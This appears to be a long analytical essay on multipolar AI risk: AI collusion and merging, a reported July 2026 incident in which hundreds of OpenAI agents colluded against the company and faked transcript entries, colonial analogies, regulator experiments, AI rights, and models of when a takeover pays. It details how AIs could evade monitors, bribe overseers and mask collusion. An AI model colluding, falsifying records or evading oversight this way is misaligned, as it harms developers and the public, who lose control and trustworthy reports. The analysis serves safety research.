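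The software engineer Wei Dai described merging long before modern AI. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AIs with companies. Companies that trade have to pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts. Companies that merge avoid some of this but then have to supervise managers with interests of their own. Two AIs might avoid both problems by building a third and giving it everything they own. If *U*_A and *U*_B measure how good an outcome is for each of them, the new AI would maximise

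U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B,

where the weight *w* depends on what they agree. Each would have to check the new AI only while they were building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than checking an AI that already exists. AIs that could not merge might instead rewrite their own goals to match, with a trusted third party checking the result. That process could stop when two groups remained, since there would be nobody left to act as the third party.

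Hanson had compared future humans to retirees choosing a country, who mainly need its people to obey the law and respect property. Dai later replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not rely on that law for protection. He also warned that an AI that lets people shut it down may be unable to merge with one that does not, which could leave safer AIs out of the most powerful alliances.

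Hanson finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into one system. Today's models can't, because nobody knows how to write a neural network's goals as a formula or make sure a new network has the intended ones. Two AIs that wanted a joint successor would first have to solve the alignment problem themselves, so merging will probably come late, if at all. Bargaining could come much earlier, since human governments do it without direct access to each other's intentions.

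### Drexler's conditions and the July break-in

Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and argues that developers can set each one to make it harder. The July 2026 break-in is a partial test of this, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together against the company's wishes.

| Condition | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | OpenAI's agents in July |
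|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | About 1,200 |
| Effect of one defector | Small | Ruins the plan | One warning to a human might have ended the attack |
| Similarity | Shared history and goals | Different or opposed goals | About 95% ran on the same model |
| Communication | Free | Restricted | A message board that OpenAI had not intended |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to others | Made once, with little visible | Days of shared work |
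| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Patchy | Shared through the board |

None of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack alerted a human, although their number and the damage that one defector could do should both have made collusion difficult. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. So either each agent was very unlikely to raise the alarm, or their decisions were closely linked, as one would expect of near-copies reading the same messages.

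Drexler's proposal survives this test, although it looks harder to carry out than he suggests. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate, had given them no reward for reporting one another and had failed to keep them apart. The case also involved only one developer's models, so it is poor evidence about how rival companies' models would treat each other. The closest example of AIs opposing each other was at Hugging Face, whose own AI agents helped its staff detect and stop the intruders. Those agents worked for the victim and had no part in the scheme, which is much closer to what Brin and Drexler have in mind.

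*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects to relying on rewards. It compares humans to children who govern a city of sociopaths and pay them from a treasure chest to inform on plotters. The arrangement lasts until the sociopaths can take the chest. Brin's proposal to reward AIs with memory and processing power has the same problem, since AIs strong enough to seize computers would not need to earn these rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the temptation to seize control would be greatest just before humans built an aligned superintelligence, because the misaligned AIs would never get another chance.

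These are good reasons to doubt that rewards would work forever. But until AIs can seize the computers, informers could still expose a dangerous system and people could shut it down.

### How rival empires divided Africa

European expansion is a useful test because the stronger parties were rivals who could not read one another's minds or merge. Britain and France had fought each other for centuries, so an African ruler in 1880 might reasonably have hoped that each would block the other's expansion.

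At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen countries, including the United States, agreed on rules for claiming African territory. A power that took a new stretch of coast had to notify the others and show that it exercised authority there. No African ruler took part. The European powers drew most of Africa's colonial borders in treaties with one another over the following decades. In 1890, for example, Germany gave up claims in East Africa and recognised British control of Zanzibar, and Britain gave Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland.

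France and Britain came close to war in 1898, when their expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile. France withdrew, and the two governments agreed on a boundary the next year. Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914, when only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent.

Rivalry sped up the conquest. Each government hurried to claim land because it feared that another would get there first, much as AI companies race because they expect their rivals to. The Berlin Conference made these races less dangerous for the Europeans but did not slow them down. When the powers went to war anyway in 1914, hundreds of thousands of Africans had to serve as soldiers and porters.

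The weaker side in colonial conflicts was also divided by rivalries. When Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec empire in 1521, most of his army came from the Aztecs' local enemies. A misaligned AI might find human allies in the same way, and many of them might believe they were using the AI.

### Why Siam, Ethiopia and Japan stayed independent

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Its kings signed trade treaties with several powers, hired advisers from different countries and modernised the government. In 1893, French gunboats still forced their way to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its lands east of the Mekong. Britain did not fight for Siam. In 1896, Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of the central river valley, because both preferred a buffer to a shared border. Siam later gave up more territory to both.

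Siam is the best precedent for the hope that rivals will protect a weaker party, but it offers only modest support. It survived because its neutrality was useful to both Britain and France. Poland also lay between rivals in the eighteenth century, but Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of its territory among themselves.

Ethiopia relied on force. Emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles from European suppliers, including the Italians, and destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence. Menelik had raised both *h* and *d* in the bargaining formula. Rivalry helped him, because competing Europeans were willing to sell him weapons. But Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas. Britain and France did not stop the invasion, and Italy occupied Ethiopia until 1941. A deal that depends on the balance of power may not survive a change in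 that balance, and AI could change it much faster than Italy did.

Japan caught up with the Western powers that had imposed unequal treaties on it in the 1850s. It copied their industry and military methods quickly enough to defeat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. By then it was Britain's ally and was building an empire of its own.

Each country had a useful position, an army or an industrial economy that the empires had to take into account. Once AI plans better than humans, humans would need an equivalent. Owning chips and power stations might be enough for a while, as long as AIs could not run them without people.

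### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference favours humans, because developers are trying to build AIs that serve people, and some may succeed, whereas no European empire existed to serve Africans. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them are on humanity's side, and humans might keep some influence through alliances, as small states do. The aligned tenth could still lose to the rest, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humans might die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. They still tentatively prefer many AIs to one.

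People also start out in control of the computers and decide what each system can access, whereas African kingdoms did not control European arms factories. But people's control helps only if they use it before they depend on systems they do not understand.

Other differences are less encouraging. Japanese engineers could learn to build a steam engine, but people may never be able to follow the work of much more capable AIs. People could use AI advisers, as Hanson expects, much as Menelik used imported rifles, but unlike rifles, the advisers might have goals of their own.

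Colonial governments also needed local people to grow crops, pay taxes and serve in their armies, which gave those people some bargaining power. People might not have that power over AIs with enough robots to do the work. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* argues against Hanson that as keeping people alive becomes a less profitable use of resources, their safety depends on property rights holding. Those rights might not hold, just as nomads lost their land when farmers took it by force. Competition might also displace people without any conflict.

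The colonial record is strong evidence against assuming that rivals will protect outsiders. It is weaker evidence that humans would lose, because it includes no case in which a great power was on the outsiders' side.

### Would one AI come to dominate?

All of this assumes that several AIs of similar strength will exist. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the question with three lengths of time: how long the first AI needs to prepare an attack (*A*), how long the second needs to prepare a defence (*D*), and how far the second lags behind the first (*L*). The first AI wins outright if

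A < L + D.

For example, if an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the second AI is ready after 18 days and survives. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the attack finishes before the second AI can defend itself. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat these figures as uncertain averages, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3% in the first case and close to 100% in the second.

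They lean towards expecting a single winner, partly because cyberattackers have an advantage when neither side has invested much. An attacker needs only one flaw, so the defender has to find nearly all of them. Greater investment could reverse this, since a rich defender may be able to fix most of the flaws in its systems.

In January 2026, the blogger Beren wrote that he expects several AIs to survive. One reason is that training a successor takes three to six months, so an AI that improves itself this way completes only one or two rounds before a rival a few months behind catches up. A faster method of self-improvement would weaken this argument. Another reason is that weaker AIs can unite against a leader. A leader with a strength of 30 can beat any one of four rivals with a strength of 20, but if strengths add up, any two rivals together can beat the leader.

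*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining the course of AI and finds the race between them too close to call. A short lag between developers makes one dominant AI less likely, but it also gives them less time for safety work.

Beren points out that security measures that stop a misaligned AI from sabotaging its rivals also stop an aligned AI from removing misaligned rivals, which makes a multipolar world more likely. Whether that is good depends on whether a world with many AIs is safer than one with a single controller. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, from the technology non-profit Foresight Institute, warns that a single controller could make its values permanent, attract ruthless people and provoke rivals to strike first. It also lists dangers of having many AIs, such as the spread of biological weapons and constant attempts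 at takeover.

### What adding developers does to the risk

If each of *N* developers independently has a 5% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ᴺ. With ten developers, that is about 40%. But one failure need not become a catastrophe if other systems contain it. Let *k* be the chance that they contain any given failure, again independently. The chance of at least one uncontained failure is then

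1 − (1 − 0.05(1 − k))ᴺ.

| Developers | *k* = 0 | *k* = 50% | *k* = 90% | *k* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

A single developer has nobody to contain its failures, so its risk stays at 5%. Ten developers are safer than one only if the others contain at least 90% of failures, and with twenty developers that rises to about 95%. Adding developers also adds potential guards, so *k* may rise with *N*, but it would have to rise quickly.

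Beren expects containment to work if defence is at least as easy as attack and enough of the AIs are aligned, much as societies survive having some criminals. Suppose ten systems can contain any failure as long as no more than four of them fail. If each has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that five or more fail is only about 0.006%. But if there is also a 1% chance that all ten share a flaw that makes them fail together, the risk of catastrophe rises to about 1%, more than 150 times as high.

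Shared flaws are quite likely, because companies use similar training methods and hire from one another. Collusion has much the same effect, because systems that side with a failed one don't contain it. So the variety of the systems matters more than their number. If ten developers copy one another so closely that their systems always fail together, the risk is 5%, the same as with one developer. With two developers whose systems fail independently and contain 90% of each other's failures, the risk is about 1%.

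## Rules and trade as restraints on AI agents

Companies obey many laws without sharing the lawmakers' goals, because breaking the law would cost them more than they would gain. Some writers hope to restrain AIs in the same way. Even if nobody can discover an AI's goals, institutions might be able to ensure that it loses more than it gains by causing harm. A misaligned system would then have no reason to get around the safeguard, even if it could.

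In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on training alone. A model may learn unintended goals or ignore its safety rules when they get in the way, and agents that behave well separately may collude once they interact. Pierucci and colleagues want to change what agents gain from each action, using public rules, monitoring, rewards and penalties while the agents are at work.

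"Distributional AGI Safety", a 2025 proposal from Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that human-level general ability will first come from many specialised agents working together. Safety would then depend on the markets and networks in which they deal. The paper proposes giving each agent a permanent cryptographic identity, keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and using smart contracts, which are agreements that a program checks and enforces automatically. These tools would make it easier to trace misconduct to a particular agent. But an unalterable record is only as accurate as what is entered in it, and OpenAI's agents faked entries in their own transcripts in July.

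### Two firms and an automatic regulator

A second, companion paper called *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea in a simulated market. Language models ran two firms in a Cournot market, where each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Both firms could sell the same two products. Each model had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The models could not send each other messages, but they saw the results of up to 30 previous rounds and kept notes on their plans.

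Firms in such a market can collude without talking. Each concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival, so both face less competition.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three of identical models and three mixed. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second added a ban to the prompt. In the third, a simple program looked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product, and another program applied penalties. These began with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and the final penalty was temporary exclusion from the market. A firm that stopped colluding could regain its good standing.

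| Result | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Games with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones, which is discouraging for the idea that using models from different developers will prevent collusion.

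Over 90 games, the regulator issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and excluded firms 12 times. Only nine games had no warning or penalty, so the rules worked mainly by correcting the agents after they had started to collude.

The collusion score uses the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the regulator monitored, so an agent that kept prices high another way would have escaped the fines and also received a good score. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests that the firms did compete more, but the fines explain part of the fall. The regulator's notices also advised firms to diversify, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this advice from that of the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

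The experiment is a fair model of commercial agents that set prices or bid in auctions, and rules like these could be useful for restraining them now. But it is a poor model of an AI that plans better than its overseers, because the regulator saw every unit the agents produced. The agents could only choose quantities, so they had no way to hack the regulator, bribe it or give it false figures.

### How much detection a fine needs

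A fine deters collusion if the fine times the chance of detection is at least the gain from colluding. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 120 minus their total output. If they compete, each earns the most by producing half the difference between 120 and the other's output. Both therefore produce 40 units, the price is 40, and each earns 40 × 40 = 1,600 per round.

If the two firms form a cartel and produce 30 units each, the price rises to 60 and each earns 1,800. Either firm could cheat by producing 45 units and earn 45 × 45 = 2,025 for one round. But if its rival then went back to competing, the cheat would earn 200 less in every later round than it did under the cartel. Patient firms can therefore keep a cartel going without any agreement.

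Collusion gains each firm 200 per round. If a regulator fines a colluding firm 1,000 with probability *p*, the average penalty is 1,000*p*, so collusion becomes unprofitable when *p* exceeds 20%. A better planner can lower *p*, for example by varying its output so that the pattern looks accidental.

| Chance of detection per round | Average profit from colluding, with a fine of 1,000 | Fine that would remove the gain |
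|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,500 | 667 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| 2% | 1,780 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,799 | 200,000 |

The regulator can raise the fine as detection gets harder, but only up to what the firm can lose. Taking a full round's profit and excluding the firm for five rounds would cost it 1,800 + 5 × 1,600 = 9,800. This would deter collusion if the chance of detection is above about 2%.

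False alarms make collusion harder to deter. If a firm that competes honestly still has a 5% chance of a fine, colluding adds only *p* − 5% to its risk, and a fine of 1,000 works only when *p* is above 25%. If a firm can make collusion look exactly like competition, guilty and innocent firms are fined equally often, and no fine of any size deters it. A better planner can therefore escape deterrence just by looking innocent, without having to defeat the regulator.

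### Giving AIs something to lose

Fines also require the AI to have something a regulator can take. The simulated firms had profits, but real AI systems own nothing. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that under current law a company owns its AI and everything the AI earns, and can delete the AI at any time. A misaligned AI that expects to be deleted anyway has little reason to fear further punishment. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, all of which corporations already have.

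Their argument starts from a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or leave the other side alone. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000. If both do, each gets 1,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. A contract not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

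Courts can enforce smaller contracts, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use for its own goals. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each. That is more than either side could get by attacking, so both do better to keep the peace even though they still want different things.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if an AI discounts heavily enough, no number of trades may be enough to sustain peace. If it values each trade at a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). That is only 3,000 when *δ* is 0.999, and it reaches 5,000 only if *δ* is at least 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value a trade a year from now at about 80% or more of a trade today. An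 AI that saw a one-in-four chance of deletion within the year would value that trade at no more than about 75%, however patient it was otherwise. Larger or more frequent trades would make peace easier to sustain.

Even enough trade does not guarantee peace. The situation becomes an assurance game, like the one between AI companies, and each side still wants to strike first if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, as evidence that people intend to cooperate.

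Under this proposal, AIs would not get every human right. An AI with full privacy could develop dangerous abilities in secret, and if an AI could copy itself freely, its copies might soon outnumber people. An AI with rights would also have duties, such as recording how it uses computing power and not buying weapons. An AI that broke the rules could lose money or access to markets.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger property rights. Each AI would own its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the computing power it needs to exist, and nobody could take these away. To the worry that an AI would keep such a bargain only at first, the paper responds in part that AIs would also need the law to protect them from one another. That is a weak reason to include humans in the bargain, since AIs may be able to bargain or merge among themselves.

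There is some evidence that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. But both groups were human, neither could plan far better than the other, and each continued to have something to sell.

### Why a stronger AI might take only a share

Contracts depend on courts that can enforce them. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would happen if no court or government could restrain the AI. He imagines one that cares nothing for people but wants zinc, which they produce. His model has four steps, and people have less power in each:

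1. *People can punish theft.* The AI buys zinc if punishing it would cost people less than letting it steal, since otherwise the threat is not believable.
2. *People cannot punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory.* The AI takes some of their zinc but leaves enough to keep them from moving.
3. *People cannot leave.* The AI taxes them, because people who lose everything have no reason to keep producing.
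4. *The AI has only one opportunity to take anything.* People produce just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance.

The second and third steps use the same formula. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything once, *s* what it can take in each later period, and *T* what it gets in each period by taking only a share. If *δ* is the value it places on the next period relative to this one, restraint pays when

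T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20, the AI takes only a share if *δ* is at least 0.5. Thompson thinks an AI would easily be that patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

The fourth and bleakest step borrows from research on bandits and producers in precolonial west central Africa. The AI can pay people now for zinc that will arrive later, or ignore them. If the zinc is worth 50 after payment and ignoring people is worth 40, the AI pays when it values the later period at 80% or more of the present one. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence level. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient.

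The last step treats humanity as a single player, but billions of people would have to hold back production together while the AI offered rewards to anyone who kept producing. An AI that can take zinc at will could also take back its payment, or force people to work. Thompson discusses slavery and argues that a patient owner would keep its workers healthy if that raised their output. But in the Congo Free State, agents of King Leopold II of Belgium took hostages to make villagers collect rubber, and enormous numbers of people died even though the colony's income depended on their labour.

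From the second step of Thompson's argument onwards, an AI that no government can punish decides how much people may keep, so people have already lost control. The argument is therefore mainly a reply to predictions of extinction.

### Patience can also favour a takeover

Thompson treats patience as a protection, but it can also give an AI a reason to seize power. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026), an AI earns a reward *r* in each period, and people shut it down with probability *p* per period. If it cooperates, its expected total is

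r/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

If it seizes control, it pays a one-time cost *C* and misses one reward, but nobody can shut it down afterwards. Its total is then

δr/(1 − δ) − C.

With *δ* at 0.99 and *p* at 1%, cooperating is worth about 50*r* and a takeover is worth 99*r* − *C*, so the AI gains from a takeover unless *C* is more than about 49 periods' reward. If *δ* is only 0.5, cooperating is worth about 2*r* and a takeover at most *r*, so the AI does better by cooperating.

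Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. If instead a failed attempt ends in shutdown, and trying has no other downside, the patient AI gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above about 51% (50/99). Good defences can therefore deter even a very patient system, but only while they would probably defeat it.

The two models are compatible. A patient AI may have good reason both to take control while people can still switch it off and to leave them productive afterwards.

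Saklakov's formula also shows a problem with AI rights. If *p* falls to zero, cooperating is worth 100*r*, more than a takeover could bring, so the AI no longer has a motive to attempt one. A right to sue anyone who deletes an AI would lower *p*. But people who can no longer switch off an AI have given up one of their main ways of controlling it. Salib and Goldstein's bargain may therefore reduce the danger of war partly by giving AIs some of the control that the war would be fought over.

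### If people have nothing an AI needs

Salib and Goldstein, like Thompson, rely on people having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour but charges $300. The lawyer should hire the accountant, since doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, so that it can use its computing power for tasks it values more.

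Trading for human labor protects people only if employing them does not use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips, so an AI that lacked chips might hire them. But people need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would want to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Trade in land or minerals would not protect people for long either, because it would end once they had sold what the AI wanted.

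Thompson's formula has the same problem. It assumes that the AI earns less after taking everything, because people then produce less. But if its own machines could earn 80 per period on the land people had occupied, and taxing people brought in only 60, the AI would do better by removing them, however patient it was. An AI that needed nothing from people might have no reason to steal from them, but could still ruin their environment. Thompson suggests that people could then pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needed nothing.

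This objection applies less to the rules in the Cournot experiment, because the regulator restrained the firms through its power over their accounts and had nothing to sell them. People could likewise restrain AIs that had no use for human work if they controlled chips, electricity or money that the AIs needed. This control might weaken gradually as people lost their economic value, or an AI might take it from them.

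### When AIs can outplan the regulator

A regulator that cannot follow what AIs are doing could use other AIs to watch them, but Pierucci and colleagues warn that more capable agents can learn to deceive weaker ones. A monitor with unknown goals also needs a reason to be honest. In the earlier example, the two colluding firms gain 400 per round between them, so they could offer a monitor almost that much to keep quiet. The monitor would refuse only if it expected to lose more by accepting, which requires somebody to watch the monitor. The chain of monitors has to end with a person or system that the firms cannot bribe or deceive.

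Courts have the same weakness. Salib and Goldstein concede that neither humans nor AIs can credibly promise not to capture the institutions that enforce contracts. They expect an AI that profits from trade to have little desire to destroy those institutions. This is plausible, but the AI could keep the courts running and still influence judges or lobby for favourable laws. It might not need to do either, because courts usually enforce bad bargains as well as good ones, and a system that plans much better than its customers could acquire much of their property through contracts they freely signed.

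Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power. They think people can control weak AIs without granting them rights, while an AI strong enough to win a war with almost no losses would have no reason to respect an agreement. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first serious candidates for rights are that strong.

A moderately powerful AI could use its earnings to become much more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and would set penalties according to how much power a violation could bring. Like the fines in the Cournot market, these penalties depend on detecting violations. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, since losing the chips would hurt AIs more than people. But an AI that could plan better than its overseers would try to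 disable such a system before attacking.

Thompson's taxes and advance payments do not need a regulator, so an AI would not undermine them by outplanning one. They protect people's usefulness to the AI but leave the AI in charge.

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late. They argue that if AIs did something frightening, people would quickly unite to take the rights away. That is probably true if the AI is still weak when it frightens people, but an AI that was good at planning would have every reason to behave well until people could no longer take its rights away.

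## Gradual loss of control among competing developers

The main danger discussed so far is AI systems that hide, cheat or attack, but people could also lose control while every system does roughly what its owner asks. This passive loss of control only requires AI to do most work faster or more cheaply than people, so it could begin before AI plans better than humans.

### Critch's production web

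In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story of gradual loss of control in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with software that helps managers run companies. The software works so well that companies let it manage their staff directly, and companies that refuse fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities increasingly trade with one another, because they can make deals faster than people. Eventually they can make everything they need without outside help. Critch calls this network the "production web".

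At first, goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. But the companies pay one another in digital currencies that regulators cannot follow, and their own boards can't tell whether they are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts are little help because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

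Nobody in the story plans this outcome. Critch retells it with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to keep up, and each version ends the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can lead. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

The weak point in this story is that companies have shareholders. An automated company could be as efficient as its rivals and still pay dividends, which shareholders could spend on protecting farmland. Whether competition would prevent this depends on how much a company loses by looking after people. Suppose companies that let AI decide everything produce half of an economy's output and grow by 20% a year, while the other half wait for human approval and grow by 10% a year. After 30 years, the cautious companies produce 7% of the output.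 But if the cautious companies decide as fast as their rivals and give up only a hundredth of their growth to look after people, they grow by 19.8% a year and still produce 49% of the output after 30 years.

Companies therefore fall much further behind competitors by waiting for people than by paying them. This makes the outcome Critch describes less likely than a milder one, in which people stay rich but have little influence over the economy.

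### Why economies, states and culture serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a general argument from this kind of story. People steer economies, states and culture through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. But these systems also serve people because they need people in order to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could work without people.

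About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, most of that money will no longer go to workers. Workers and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people easier to replace. People might still be richer than today while directing a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and some people could not afford necessities.

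States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the courts. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would have less to fear from its own forces or from protesters. Officials also use judgement when they apply the law. If AI drafts and interprets laws, the laws may become too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

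Culture has needed people to pass it on, so an idea that ruins the communities that believe it tends to die out with them. Once AI systems can create, spread and respond to ideas, a harmful idea could survive without human believers. An AI persona has already spread this way on a small scale. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became an emotional and hostile character called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, later models learned from what they wrote, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

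### A state that needs its workers less

A simple example shows how a state's incentives could change. Suppose national income is $1,000 billion, and the state taxes income from work at 35% and income from capital, including AI, at 20%.

| $ billion | Labour's share is 60% | Labour's share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Income from work | 600 | 100 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 900 |
| Tax on work | 210 | 35 |
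| Tax on capital | 80 | 180 |
| Total revenue | 290 | 215 |
| Part of revenue that comes from work | 72% | 16% |
| Revenue lost if workers earn a fifth less | 42 | 7 |

The state can easily make up the lost revenue. It could raise the tax on capital to about 28%, or, if AI doubled national income, the old rates would bring in $430 billion.

The change in the last row is harder to repair. Suppose schools and hospitals cost $40 billion, and workers would earn a fifth less without them. When labour's share is 60%, closing them would lose the state $42 billion in tax, so even a ruler who cared only about money would keep them open. When it is 10%, closing them would lose $7 billion and save $40 billion. People then have to rely on their votes or the government's goodwill. They also lose much of the power to strike, because AI can keep most of the economy running without them.

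Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil money and depend less on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for public jobs and subsidies, though citizens have little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so existing institutions can protect people after a state stops needing their taxes. But Norway still needs its people as soldiers, officials and workers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if AI filled those roles too.

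### How losses in one area spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the economy can influence the state, and the state can influence culture, even though people might hope to use the state to correct the economy or culture to correct the state. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies have similar reasons to oppose rules that would slow automation.

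Even a good remedy can move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they now depend for money on a government that no longer needs their work.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point for loss of control, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. If enough people come to believe that handing decisions to AI is wise, they may vote for it, even while they still have jobs and full political rights.

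*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reports a computer simulation in which standard safeguards, such as ways to contest AI decisions, delayed an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but did not prevent it. This is weak evidence because the dates depend on how quickly Sahoo assumes institutions lose their skills.

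### Why loyal AI systems may not be enough

Rivalry among developers is part of the cause of a gradual loss of control, although the case for having many developers was that rival AIs might stop one another from taking over. If there were only one developer, it could build in time for human approval without losing customers. If there are twenty and just one sells a system that acts without approval, its customers put pressure on the other developers' customers to use one too.

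This pressure remains even if every AI is loyal to its user. A loyal AI would tell a company's owner that waiting for approval was losing sales. It might also warn that society was becoming dangerously dependent on AI. The owner could agree with both and still drop the approvals, because keeping them would not stop rivals from dropping theirs. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in an interview with Rob Wiblin that a perfectly aligned personal AI would not end this competition.

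It also matters whose goals an AI serves. A ministry's AI might faithfully pursue the ministry's targets and still produce a result that neither the minister nor the public would have chosen.

Competition may also make AI systems less aligned over time. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what happens once people have nothing an AI needs and cannot seriously hurt it. Only the AI's alignment then protects them. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, that alignment lasts only while somebody reliably penalises misaligned variants. Customers could do this by leaving, but only if they notice the misalignment and dislike it.

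Critch therefore wants developers to align individual systems, and he wants governments to reduce the competitive pressure on everyone. His restaurant example suggests that reducing this pressure may sometimes be easier than it sounds, since persuading a whole group to change its plans can be easier than persuading one member to leave.

### Would people keep their property and their votes?

The researcher Tom Davidson replies in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people will still own the companies, the chips and the AIs, so the profits will go to people even if wages disappear. If AIs earned wages, governments could take more than half in tax. He also argues that people with money would decide which films, news and AI companions succeed. Those who chose badly would visibly suffer, and others would learn from them.

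These are good reasons to doubt that people who own assets would become poor. But ownership depends on the state enforcing it, and the state would have less reason to. People who live entirely on investments could not earn back what they lost, as a worker who loses her savings can. Davidson suggests that governments could give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns, so people would not need a new payment every year. This would help, although a later government could still take the investments away. His argument about culture is weaker, because culture shapes what people want to buy.

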